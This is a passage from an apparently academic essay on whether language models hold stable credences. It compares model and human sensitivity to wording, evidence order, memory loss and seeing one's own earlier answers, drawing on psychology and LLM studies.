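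Most of the human figure is probably due to chance, because each version of a text received only ten human answers. If a population is evenly split between two labels, two groups of ten people who read the same instruction will typically differ by about 22 percentage points, while two batches of 100 replies from an evenly split model will typically differ by about 7. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller human samples may have inflated the distances. A more informative result is that the human distances hardly varied from one change to another (a standard deviation of 0.03), while those of the models varied a lot (0.14).

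The last column is therefore a better guide to people than the distances. New labels changed both groups' answers, and some of that change was unavoidable because answers on a seven-point scale can't line up exactly with five labels. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. That is a fair summary but too simple, because reversing the labels did shift people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelled labels did shift their choice of emotion. The tests treat all the answers as independent, although each person labelled 20 texts, so they are probably too likely to detect effects in people.

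Only the request to be careful clearly affected people more than models. A plausible reason is that people can put more or less effort into a dull task, whereas these models had to give a label without reasoning first.

People may also have looked steady because, as Li and colleagues admit, some annotators may have ignored the instruction once they knew the task. Someone who has already rated 15 texts remembers how the scale works, so a misspelled label will hardly affect their ratings. A model that starts each text in a fresh context has to read the misspelling as if for the first time. So part of people's greater steadiness may come from remembering the task rather than from having firmer opinions about the texts.

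### Guilt and the order of evidence

Asking how likely it is that a defendant is guilty comes much closer to asking about credence than asking how offensive a comment is or which emotion it expresses. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), a study led from City St George's, University of London, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, with people who had judged the same criminal cases in an earlier experiment.

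There were six cases, all simplified from real Polish trials. Each had one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, in either order. The reader rated the probability of guilt from 1 ("definitely innocent") to 10 ("definitely guilty"). Half of the time, roughly, the reader also had to give a rating after the first passage. The 120 people, who included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background, gave 715 final ratings. Each model gave 720, starting afresh for every case. These were the average final ratings:

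| Last evidence | Earlier rating? | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating | No | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Exonerating | Yes | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Incriminating | No | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Incriminating | Yes | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

People and models gave more weight to whatever came last. Putting the incriminating evidence last raised the average rating by about 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Someone who updates by the rules of probability ends up with the same credence whichever of two pieces of evidence comes first. Nothing in the cases suggested that the order was itself a hint, though a reader could treat it as one because writers often put their conclusion last.

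According to research on jurors that Bessis and colleagues cite, one possible explanation for the human effect is that jurors recall the latest evidence most easily. The models can't have forgotten earlier evidence in the same sense, because the whole case was in their context word for word, though they may still draw more heavily on later text. Forgetting therefore partly excuses the effect in people but not in models.

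The patterns differ most in the effect of the early rating. In people, it strengthened the effect of the last passage, lowering the final rating by 0.54 points when that passage was exonerating and raising it by 0.39 when it was incriminating. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating by 0.70 points in the exonerating case and 1.27 in the incriminating case. In GPT-5.2, it made almost no difference in the exonerating case and raised the final rating by 0.33 points in the incriminating case. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier number, which is still in the context, but they did not test this.

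They also tried three alternative instructions on the models. Asking GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about 0.3 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled the effect. None of the instructions eliminated the order effect in either model.

The people read Polish, while the models read an English translation. The models also received a standard opening line telling them they are helpful assistants. Neither difference seems likely to explain effects of this size.

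Other studies have found order effects in models but not in people, which is limited evidence that the two differ. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied the order of questions about affordable housing nearby and further away. The order shifted the estimated effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 in four open models and by 0.04 in people, a shift that could be due to chance. But the margin of error for people allowed for a shift of 0.16, as large as the shifts in two of the four models. The paper cautions that these results do not prove that models are more sensitive to order than people are.

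### A crowd of people and one set of weights

When a model answers a question 100 times, the replies all come from the same weights and the same text and differ only through the random draw of tokens, whereas 100 people would bring different memories, habits and reasons to their answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, warns against treating such replies as if they came from separate participants. With a thousand replies, we can estimate precisely how one model responds to one prompt, but we have little evidence about models in general. If each model counts as one subject, the study of instructions had hundreds of human subjects but only five models.

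The difference also affects how easy it is to see a shift. Suppose 100 people read a comment and 50 call it offensive. A new version of the question asks whether the comment is "abusive". Of the 50, 20 have moderated online forums and use "abusive" only for threats and slurs, so they would say no. But 20 of the people who said no before use the word for any unkind remark, so they would say yes. The total is still 50, so D is 0, although 40 people would have given a different answer.

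A model has only one training history, so there may be nothing to offset a shift. If the new wording lowers its probability of a yes from 0.5 to 0.3, D is 0.03, and the model looks less steady than the crowd, even though a drop of that size could come from as few as 20 changed replies in 100. The same problem arose with the 30-point effect, which could come from anything between 30 and 90 switches. Here it also biases the comparison, because differences between people can cancel out in a way that repeated draws from one probability cannot.

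Small groups make people look less steady than they are, while cancellation has the opposite effect. We can't determine from Li and colleagues' data which effect is larger.

A few studies have asked the same annotators to label the same items twice. *Consistency is Key* (2025) found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of texts on a five-point scale, then did so again after a long delay with the two texts in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. If every change was a single point, between a fifth and a third of the ratings changed. Many individual answers therefore change even when the overall human result is stable, and even though memory can help people repeat their earlier answers.

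The guilt ratings raise a similar problem with effect sizes, which psychologists often express in standard deviations. Bessis and colleagues' statistics imply that ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points among people and 0.65 for GPT-5.2. In standard deviations, the order effect is about 0.5 for people and 0.6 for GPT-5.2, so the model seems slightly more sensitive to order, although its average rating moved less than a third as far. This happens because the shift is divided by the disagreement between people in the first case and by the random variation in the model's own replies in the second. For a question about credence, the shift in points is the better measure, because how far someone's confidence moved does not depend on how much other people disagree with them.

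These results bear on L3, the premise that changing a model's prompt is like asking a differently situated subject. In both studies, the different versions went to different people, or mostly different people, while the models kept the same weights throughout. Synonyms and small changes of grammar hardly changed the five open models' answers, and the order of evidence affected GPT-5.2 less than it affected people. If a new prompt were equivalent to a new subject, we would expect almost any rewording to change a model's answers a lot. L3 may hold for some prompts, but a change of wording alone does not create a new situation.

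### Changes that carry no meaning

Sensitivity to typing errors looks worse for a model than sensitivity to other changes of wording. New labels can change what a question means, and even the order of evidence could be a hint. A misspelled instruction may show that somebody typed in a hurry, but it is not evidence about whether a comment is offensive or a defendant guilty. In the terms used earlier, cr(P | E) equals cr(P), so any systematic shift is a mistake.

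They also undermine L4's excuse. That excuse is reasonable for a witness who has read the newspaper, but not for one who has only noticed a misprint.

Lin describes an experiment in which renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had reported in GPT models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's results varied by about 46% when only the character separating the examples in a prompt was changed.

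In the emotion task, the effect of typing errors depended on where they were. Errors in the body of the instruction moved Li and colleagues' five models by only about 0.05 on average, while errors in the labels moved them by 0.17. A person can recognise a misspelled label and choose it anyway, but a model has to write it out token by token, and an unfamiliar spelling changes the probabilities of those tokens. Part of the shift may therefore come from the method of answering rather than the model's opinions, much as the probability of "Yes" is not quite a credence.

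That defence doesn't cover everything. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, extra spaces and similar damage to standard test questions, most of them multiple-choice questions that a model answers with a single letter. They checked that almost all of the altered questions could still be answered. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change of this kind lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Typing errors alone lowered Opus's accuracy by about 2 points on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Letting Opus reason step by step reduced the average loss from the worst such changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

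These are net losses, so more answers may have changed than the figures show, including some that went from wrong to right. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of an error from chance. They also did not test people, who misread damaged text too.

Their results matter because the five models in Li and colleagues' study were already small and old when it appeared in 2025. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, has 70 billion weights, and three of the others have only 7 or 8 billion. The supposedly neutral changes affected the largest model least in all four tasks, which suggests that the problem shrinks with size, and a later case also shows smaller framing effects in stronger models. But larger models are not always less sensitive to meaningless changes. In the experiment with separators, a Llama model with 70 billion weights was more sensitive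 on one test than a version with 8 billion. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in *Brittlebench*, and neither it nor Opus 4.5 is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current models remains uncertain.

The sampling temperature also affects how large a change in a model's answers looks. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, below the value of 1 that Keeling and Street recommend. Suppose a typing error moves the gap between the scores of two labels from 0.5 to −0.5. The first label's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38 at a temperature of 1, and from 0.70 to 0.30 at 0.6. The lower temperature makes the same change in scores look larger when the two labels are close, and smaller when one is far ahead.

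A rating can also change without a change in credence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), changing the wording and order of a story about a doctor affected how harshly GPT-4o judged a character, but not how harshly people did. The same change had no detectable effect on the probabilities that GPT-4o and Claude reported, although the order in which the researchers asked for those probabilities did affect them. If a typing error changes how a model labels a rude comment, that is a reason to distrust the label. To show that the model lacks a stable credence, researchers would have to find that the same kind of error also changes its probabilities.

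## People with impaired memory: which attitudes and moods survive

A model in a fresh context has no record of the last question it answered, and the nearest human equivalent is a person with severe amnesia. In anterograde amnesia, damage to the hippocampus or certain other structures deep in the brain leaves a person unable to form new memories they can consciously recall. They can understand a question and answer it sensibly, but they forget it once distracted.

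People with impaired memory can help test M2, the premise that a person's memory and conduct can anchor a standing credence. If their attitudes last even when they can't recall what formed them, then attitudes don't depend on memory of particular events to last, and a model's lack of such memory matters less.

### A choice that the patients forgot

Since the 1950s psychologists have used the free-choice method to study how choices affect preferences. People rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. According to the traditional explanation, people feel uneasy about turning down something they liked and get rid of the unease by liking it less. This explanation seems to require that they remember the choice.

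Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tried the method on 12 patients with amnesia and 12 other people of similar age and education. The patients had roughly average intelligence scores, but on a test of delayed memory they averaged 59, where the general population averages 100. The experiment took one session:

1. Each person ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked, then ranked a second set of 15.
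2. For three minutes they named American cities that began with given letters. This distracted them from the prints.
3. They chose six times between two pairs of prints, picking the pair they would rather hang at home. Five of the choices involved new prints. In the other, one pair contained the prints the person had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained the 6th and 12th.
4. After naming some foreign cities, they ranked both sets again according to how they felt "right now".
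5. They tried to pick out the four prints from the crucial choice and to say which ones they had chosen.

Among the patients, the chosen prints rose by an average of 1.13 places and the rejected ones fell by 1.20, a spread of 2.33. The spread in the other group was 1.98, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Prints with the same ranks in the other set, which participants never chose between, showed almost no spread.

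Both groups were poor at picking out the four prints. When they did pick one out, the comparison group correctly labelled it as chosen or rejected 91% of the time, while the patients did so 44% of the time, no better than guessing. These percentages are based on only about 16 prints in one group and 12 in the other, but they fit what doctors already knew about the patients.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change a preference even if the person forgets the choice. They added that the change might have happened during the choice, while the patients still had the prints in mind. In a second experiment, 16 of 32 Harvard students had to count tones while they chose and while they ranked the prints again. The students who counted could later pick out 35% of the prints, compared with 67% for the others, but the spread was nearly the same in both groups (1.35 and 1.32).

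### A spread without a change of mind

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in the free-choice method that affects half a century of research. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain the flaw with simulations, but a small example is enough to show it.

Suppose a woman's liking for print A is always 6 out of 10 and her liking for print B is always 8, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high. One day she gives both prints a 7, because A came out too high and B too low. A researcher concludes that she likes them equally and asks her to choose. She picks B because she likes it more. When she rates the prints again, the chosen print's rating will on average rise by a point to 8 and the rejected print's will fall by a point to 6, although her liking for them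 never changed.

The unchosen set of prints in the 2001 experiment does not fix this flaw, because no choice revealed which of those prints a person preferred. A better control is to have people rate the items twice before choosing. Studies that use this order still find a spread, which must come from the flaw because a choice cannot affect ratings made before it. A spread in people who have forgotten their choice is therefore poor evidence that the choice changed anything.

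Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the flaw properly and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. In an earlier review of 18 studies, the average was 0.61. So choices seem to change preferences, but by less than psychologists had thought.

### The same question with a better control

Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test on patients with this control. People rated 120 holiday destinations from 1 to 8 in two rounds. They made 30 choices between closely rated destinations before the second round and 30 after it. At the end they saw each destination again and said whether they had chosen or rejected it. A pair counted as remembered only if they were right about both destinations.

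The patients showed a large spread when the choice came between the two ratings, much as in 2001, but it was no larger than when the choice came last. In both patients and healthy people, choosing made a difference only for pairs that counted as remembered.

| | Lieberman and colleagues | Chammat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12 with marked amnesia, half of them from Korsakoff's syndrome | 12 with mild cognitive impairment that mainly affected memory |
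| Choices that counted, per person | 1 | 60 |
| Control for the flaw | None that works | Half of the choices came after both ratings |
| Patients' memory for their choices | 44% correct (guessing gives 50%) | 27% correct (guessing gives 25%) |
| Did forgotten choices change preferences? | Yes | No |

The later study is better evidence about forgotten choices because it compares the spread with what the flaw alone produces. Its patients had milder memory problems, but they did little better than chance at recalling their choices, so the difference matters less than it seems to.

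The claim that remembered choices changed the patients' preferences is less well supported. If r is the share of pairs they truly remembered, and they guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance of success, then r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.268, so r is about 0.02. Over 90% of the pairs counted as remembered would then have been lucky guesses. Preferences may also influence guesses. Someone who now likes the idea of Rio may say that they chose it, so a change in liking could make a pair look remembered. Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, had already raised this possibility for healthy people. Chammat and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only answers that people said they were sure of, which supports the claim somewhat, although people can also be sure of a guess.

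Both studies still suggest that the patients' preferences lasted. The flaw produces a spread only if a choice reveals a liking the patient still has at the second rating. If the woman had lost her preference for B along with her memory of the session, her choice could not have predicted her later ratings. So the patients' large spread is evidence of a lasting preference, whether it came from the flaw or from a real effect of choosing. This evidence concerns preferences for pictures and holidays over a single session, not credences, but it counts against the idea that people need memories of particular events to keep an attitude.

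The disagreement also matters for carry-over in within-subjects designs. A researcher could give people with severe amnesia both versions of the disease problem, an hour apart. If forgotten choices have no influence, this would be the closest human match to giving a model each version in a fresh context. But if Lieberman and colleagues were right that forgotten choices still have an influence, the first version would affect how even these people approached the second.

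### Context effects that depend on memory

Remembering a first answer can hide the effect of a new wording, as appears to have happened with the students who answered the disease problem twice. Memory can also create context effects, because an earlier question can only influence someone who still has it in mind.

A classic survey asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Fewer people said yes if they had first been asked about abortion when the baby has a serious defect, probably because not wanting another child seemed a weaker reason by comparison. In *Measurement*, a review of how ageing affects survey answers, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz reports that question order made a difference of 19.5 percentage points among younger people. The effect shrank with age and was absent in people of 65 and over.

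Older people may be less affected by question order because they have firmer opinions, or because they are less likely to have the first question in mind when they answer the second. Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues (2007), in *The Perils of Interpreting Age Differences in Attitude Reports*, found evidence for the second explanation. They measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Older people with good working memory showed the order effect, as younger people did, but older people with poor working memory did not. Firmer opinions would explain this difference only if they happened to go with poor working memory. The researchers could not assign people good or poor memory at random, so other differences between the groups may have played a part.

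Poor memory increases a different context effect, in which people in telephone surveys tend to pick the last option they hear. When Americans were asked whether divorce should be easier or harder to get and heard "more difficult" last, that answer gained 5 points among those under 55, which could be chance, and 36 points among those 70 and over. But when younger and older adults chose the most attractive of four cities from a written list, which let them look back at the options instead of remembering them, the order affected both groups about equally.

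The number of context effects a person shows is therefore a poor guide to how settled their opinions are. Someone who forgets the question about the baby will look steadier than someone who remembers it, without having thought any harder about abortion. A model that gets each question in a fresh context can't show question-order effects, so their absence isn't evidence of settled opinions.

### Sadness without a known cause

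People carry more than memories from one question to the next. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) tested whether a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, they showed sad and happy film clips to five patients whose amnesia came from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain.

National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the patients took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips. They also answered a questionnaire about their feelings before the clips, right after them, after the memory test and again about half an hour later. Most patients remembered only a handful of details, while five healthy people remembered six to eight times as many. Yet the patients' feelings lasted for at least half an hour. One woman cried for several minutes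 during the sad clips and later could not recall any details, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

Sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy group. Feinstein suggested that people find it hard to deal with sadness when they don't know where it came from. The psychologist Merel Kindt told National Geographic that the researchers could have tested this by giving the patients a reason for their sadness. The article also suggests that the patients' physical state may have kept the feelings going. Five patients is a very small group, though the feelings persisted in all of them.

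### Does a passing mood change what people say about their lives?

A lingering mood matters here only if it affects people's answers to questions about something else. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported an example in 1983. As Simonsohn (2015) recounts in *Rain & Happiness*, an assistant phoned University of Illinois students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. On a ten-point scale, their answers were about 1.7 points higher on sunny days. The difference disappeared if the assistant first drew their attention to the weather.

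Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use their mood as a clue to how their life is going, and ignore it if they realise it has some other cause. On this account, a student treats a good mood as evidence that life is good, but stops relying on it after noticing the sunshine and seeing that the mood is irrelevant. This is a fairly sensible way to answer a hard question quickly, even though it leads to mistakes.

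The effect looks too large to be true. Simonsohn points out that it exceeds the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. He also describes an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, where he judges the weather's effect to be basically zero. Others read the Australian data as showing a small but real effect, similar to that of acquiring a mild disability.

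*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) reviews the other attempts to confirm that mood affects reported life satisfaction. A study of almost one million Americans found no effect of the weather on life satisfaction. Another team ran nine experiments that changed people's moods, with five to ten times as many participants as the original studies. The average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original size. Simonsohn cautions that the failures to find a weather effect do not refute the general theory that people consult their moods.

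Earlier questions can have a larger effect than mood does. In a large Gallup survey that Lucas cites as an exception to the small effects, questions about politics moderately lowered people's reported life satisfaction immediately afterwards. A single question that turned their attention back to their own lives removed the effect.

In another study, people rated their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of an hour-long interview. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.62, but both correlated about equally with the same people's answers from previous years, at 0.40 to 0.50. If people simply made up an opinion each time, their answers would not correlate across years. The changes within the hour look more like random error around a lasting view, although lasting circumstances such as health and income could also keep the answers similar.

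### Context that a researcher cannot see or reset

A researcher can recreate the context in which a model answered but not the one in which a person did, because a person's context includes mood, hunger and tiredness, which don't appear in the transcript. People may not be able to report these accurately either. Feinstein gives the example, quoted in Medical Xpress (2010), of a nursing home patient who feels sad and lonely because the staff neglect them, but can't remember the neglect. A researcher could not discover the cause by asking the patient.

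Suppose a man says he is 80% sure of something when he is rested and 60% sure when he is tired. A researcher who asks him the same question on several days, without knowing how he slept, will see his answers vary between 60% and 80% and attribute the variation to chance. If an extra line in a prompt changed a model's stated confidence by the same amount, the researcher could identify the line and call the result prompt-dependence. People may therefore seem less dependent on context than they are, because researchers mistake some context effects for random error.

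Hidden states such as tiredness distort results less when researchers compare groups, because random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of tired people in each. When researchers ask one person twice, they can't tell how much of a change came from the new wording and how much from tiredness.

This weakens L2, the premise that most of what a person carries stays in place between two questions. The size of the problem depends on how strongly such states affect answers. The large studies of mood found weak effects, at least on life satisfaction, and they don't show how much fatigue changes people's confidence about facts. Without such evidence, it would be wrong to attribute most of people's unexplained changes of answer to hidden context effects.

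### The argument from amnesia

People with amnesia also provide a direct argument from parity about models, which is that we should apply the same standard to both.

- P1. People with severe amnesia have almost no memory of one conversation by the time of the next.
- P2. These people have credences.
- P3. So a lack of memory between conversations does not by itself rule out credences.
- P4. So a model's lack of memory between conversations does not by itself rule out its having credences.

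P2 is hard to deny. A retired geography teacher with amnesia may not remember what she had for breakfast, but she still knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She will say so if asked today or tomorrow, and she will correct a grandchild who says it is Sydney.

The argument covers only some credences. If a nurse tells the teacher at ten o'clock that her daughter's visit has moved to Thursday, the teacher may have forgotten by eleven, and nobody would say that she still believes it. Similarly, the argument allows a model to have standing credences about what it learned in training, but it doesn't support the claim that the model still believes something a user told it in another conversation.

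A critic can reply that the teacher has lost much less than the argument implies, and that she keeps a continuity that a model in a fresh context lacks entirely. She still has her skills, her habits and her memories from before the injury. *Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy with people with profound amnesia, adds that they can still learn the emotional value of new experiences and use it to make decisions, which helps them maintain relationships. She also has one body, so other people can compare what she does with what she says. If she insists that a stove is cold but refuses to touch it, they will doubt that she believes it.

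The counter-reply is that a model's weights retain what it learned in training, just as the teacher retains her old knowledge. Her belief about Canberra depends on something she learned long ago, which survives every conversation she forgets, and not on this morning's mood or any new habit.

The critic's other points do less to distinguish the teacher from the model. The body carries moods from one occasion to the next, but a mood might disturb an opinion and doesn't keep it steady. The teacher can learn from events she has forgotten, which is a real difference from the model, but this gives her more ways to change between conversations, while the model's weights stay the same. M1 requires a credence to last, and a state can last in something that learns nothing new.

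The critic's best remaining argument is about conduct. People can check the teacher's words against the single record of her actions, whereas one set of weights can produce thousands of separate conversations at once. Even so, the observation that models forget is no longer enough to support M3. Its defenders also have to explain why old knowledge can anchor a credence in a person but weights cannot anchor one in a model.

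They might do so by showing that the weights produce different answers on separate occasions. We credit the teacher with a belief about Canberra partly because she gives the same answer each time, without remembering that she has given it before. If she alternated between Canberra and Sydney all week, her amnesia would not be a reason to keep saying that she believed either.

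## A model that can or cannot see its first answer

If a teacher with amnesia keeps naming Canberra as the capital of Australia, that is good evidence that she believes it, because she can't be repeating an answer she remembers. But a language model's earlier answers usually stay in its context for the rest of the conversation, so a model that repeats an answer may be relying on those instead of on anything in its weights.

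Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured a model's confidence in an answer, then asked again with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". They point out that nobody can hide the first answer from people this way, because people remember it and the confidence they reported.

### Asking twice about a latitude

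Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights. Each question gave two options for a city's latitude, the true figure and one 50% too high or too low. Gemma got about 76% of the questions right.

One question offers 16.8 (option a) and 25.3 (option b) as the latitude of a place called Ban Pa Sak. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model has to reply "My answer is:a" or "My answer is:b". The researchers record its choice and its confidence. Suppose it picks b, which is wrong.
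2. A second prompt repeats the question and the model's reply. In half of the conditions the reply still names b. In the other half it reads "My answer is xx", and the prompt explains that "xx" has replaced the original answer.
3. The prompt then describes advice from another language model with a stated accuracy. The adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or has its own answer replaced by "xx". There was no real adviser, so the researchers could choose the advice freely.
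4. The prompt says that the model can change its answer, and asks for a final one.

The stated accuracy ran from 50% to 100% in steps of 10. That makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each.

To compute confidence, the researchers took the model's scores for the tokens "a" and "b" at the point where it had to name an option. If xᵢ is the score of option i, then

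confidence in i = exp(xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / τ).

The same formula turns scores into probabilities when a model draws a token. Gemma drew its answers at a temperature (τ) of 1, but Kumaran and colleagues computed its confidence with τ = 3.3. They chose 3.3 because it brought confidence closest to accuracy on 40,000 other questions, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time. If the score of b is 4 points higher than that of a, Gemma picks b 98% of the time, but its recorded confidence in b is only 1 / (1 + exp(−4 / 3.3)) ≈ 0.77.

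The rescaling never changes which option is ahead, but it makes the 0.77 depend partly on how often Gemma was right about thousands of other cities. We therefore need a further argument to call it Gemma's credence about this city.

### How often the answer changed

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Most of the changes came after the adviser disagreed.

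| Model | Changed after opposing advice, first answer visible | Changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Average gap over all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | 24.5 points |

A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the model could not follow the advice and did not analyse it further.

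The cases without advice matter more for the question of credence. When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer but not the adviser's, it never changed its answer. When it could see neither, it changed about 12.5% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues don't state this figure, but it follows from their averages. The three kinds of advice were equally common, and Gemma almost never abandoned a hidden answer that the adviser agreed with, so the rate without advice is about 3 × 32.5 − 85.0 = 12.5.

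This condition measures how unstable Gemma's answers are when someone simply asks again, and some of that instability is chance. If a model picks its favoured option with probability p each time, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 12.5% when p is about 0.93, so Gemma could have changed this many answers even if its probabilities never moved.

GPT-4o was much less stable. It changed 35.2% of its answers when both were hidden and 0.7% when it could see its own. The researchers had given it harder questions, with wrong options much closer to the truth, so that its accuracy would be similar to Gemma's.

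The confidence figures show the effect of the record more directly. When Gemma 3 12B saw neither its first answer nor any advice, its average confidence in its first choice stayed within 0.001 of its earlier value. When it saw its first answer, its confidence rose by 0.21. Yet the answer contained no new information about Ban Pa Sak, because Gemma had produced it from the same question and weights it was about to use again. In the terms used earlier, cr(P | E) should equal cr(P), so the extra confidence is a mistake.

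GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice rose by 0.14 when the answer was visible and fell by 0.15 when it was hidden. Part of the fall may come from the flaw that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice method. A model tends to choose the option that happens to score well in the first context, so a second measurement of that option in a slightly different context tends to be lower.

### Is the model just copying?

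A model could keep a visible answer without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a task it always got right, picking the even number from a pair, and planted the wrong answer in its first reply. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it was evidently still using the question. However, it kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time, although it never chose the wrong number on its own.

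A second possibility is that text in the context influences the model more than knowledge in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything Gemma needed was in its context. The gap remained. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

Telling Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size removed the gap. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). So Gemma favoured a visible answer only when the conversation presented it as Gemma's own.

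Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same preference in six other open models. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, put each option in turn either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. On a test of general knowledge, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was in the model's reply, depending on how they measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, a newer model from OpenAI, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

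Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. In the open models, the total was 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user, and higher, at 198% to 315%, when they appeared as the model's own. These totals are hard to reconcile with a single set of credences.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have been confident in, since otherwise it would have given another. That inference would be sensible for someone who had worked something out and forgotten how, but it fails here because the researchers put all four answers in the model's turn.

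### Is "xx" itself an odd thing to read?

A model rarely sees a conversation in which its own reply is "My answer is xx", followed by a note that somebody has replaced the original. It might take the replacement as a sign that its original answer was wrong. Hiding the answer would then also give the model a reason to doubt it, and the difference between the hidden and visible conditions would be larger than the effect of removing the answer alone.

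The objection looks weak for Gemma 3 12B. If reading "xx" made Gemma doubt its answer, its average confidence should have fallen, but it did not. And when the visible answer was presented as another model's, Gemma changed it as often as it changed hidden answers, even though no "xx" was shown. The objection is stronger for GPT-4o, whose confidence did fall. The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoids the problem because the answer is visible in both versions.

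*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used a more natural placeholder, "(answer submitted)". The models completed a statement correctly, read the same wrong answer from three other agents, then completed the statement again. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the others' wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when it could not. So hiding an answer can have a large effect even when the placeholder is not "xx", at least in that model.

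The cleaner test is still the one described earlier, which uses two fresh contexts and never mentions an earlier answer.

### What steadiness within a conversation is worth

If a model gives the same answer at the beginning and end of a conversation, the repetition is stronger evidence of a settled view when a model without one would be unlikely to repeat itself.

Suppose a model with a standing credence would repeat a visible answer 99% of the time, and a model without one would do so 95% of the time because it follows its record. An observer who starts out undecided between the two and sees the answer repeated should put the probability that the model has a standing credence at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51, so the repetition is almost no evidence. If the answer is hidden and the rates are 90% and 50%, a repetition raises the probability to 0.64. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4o's change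 from 0.7% to 35.2% suggests that the record can matter this much.

A model that can see its first answer can stick to it even when that answer was random. In an experiment described in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers used a random draw to determine which option a model chose and left that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched it about 99% of the time. A different draw would have produced an equally steady preference for another option. Similarly, the students who answered the disease problem twice often stuck to whatever the first wording had led them to choose.

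The hidden condition is a proper test of M3. If a model has nothing besides its context to anchor a credence, hiding its first answer should reduce agreement with that answer to roughly the 50% expected from coin tosses. Gemma 3 12B agreed with its hidden answer about 87% of the time and GPT-4o about 65%. Seeing the first answer therefore accounts for about a quarter of Gemma's agreement above 50% when it was visible (12.5 of 50 points) and 70% of GPT-4o's (34.5 of 49.3 points).

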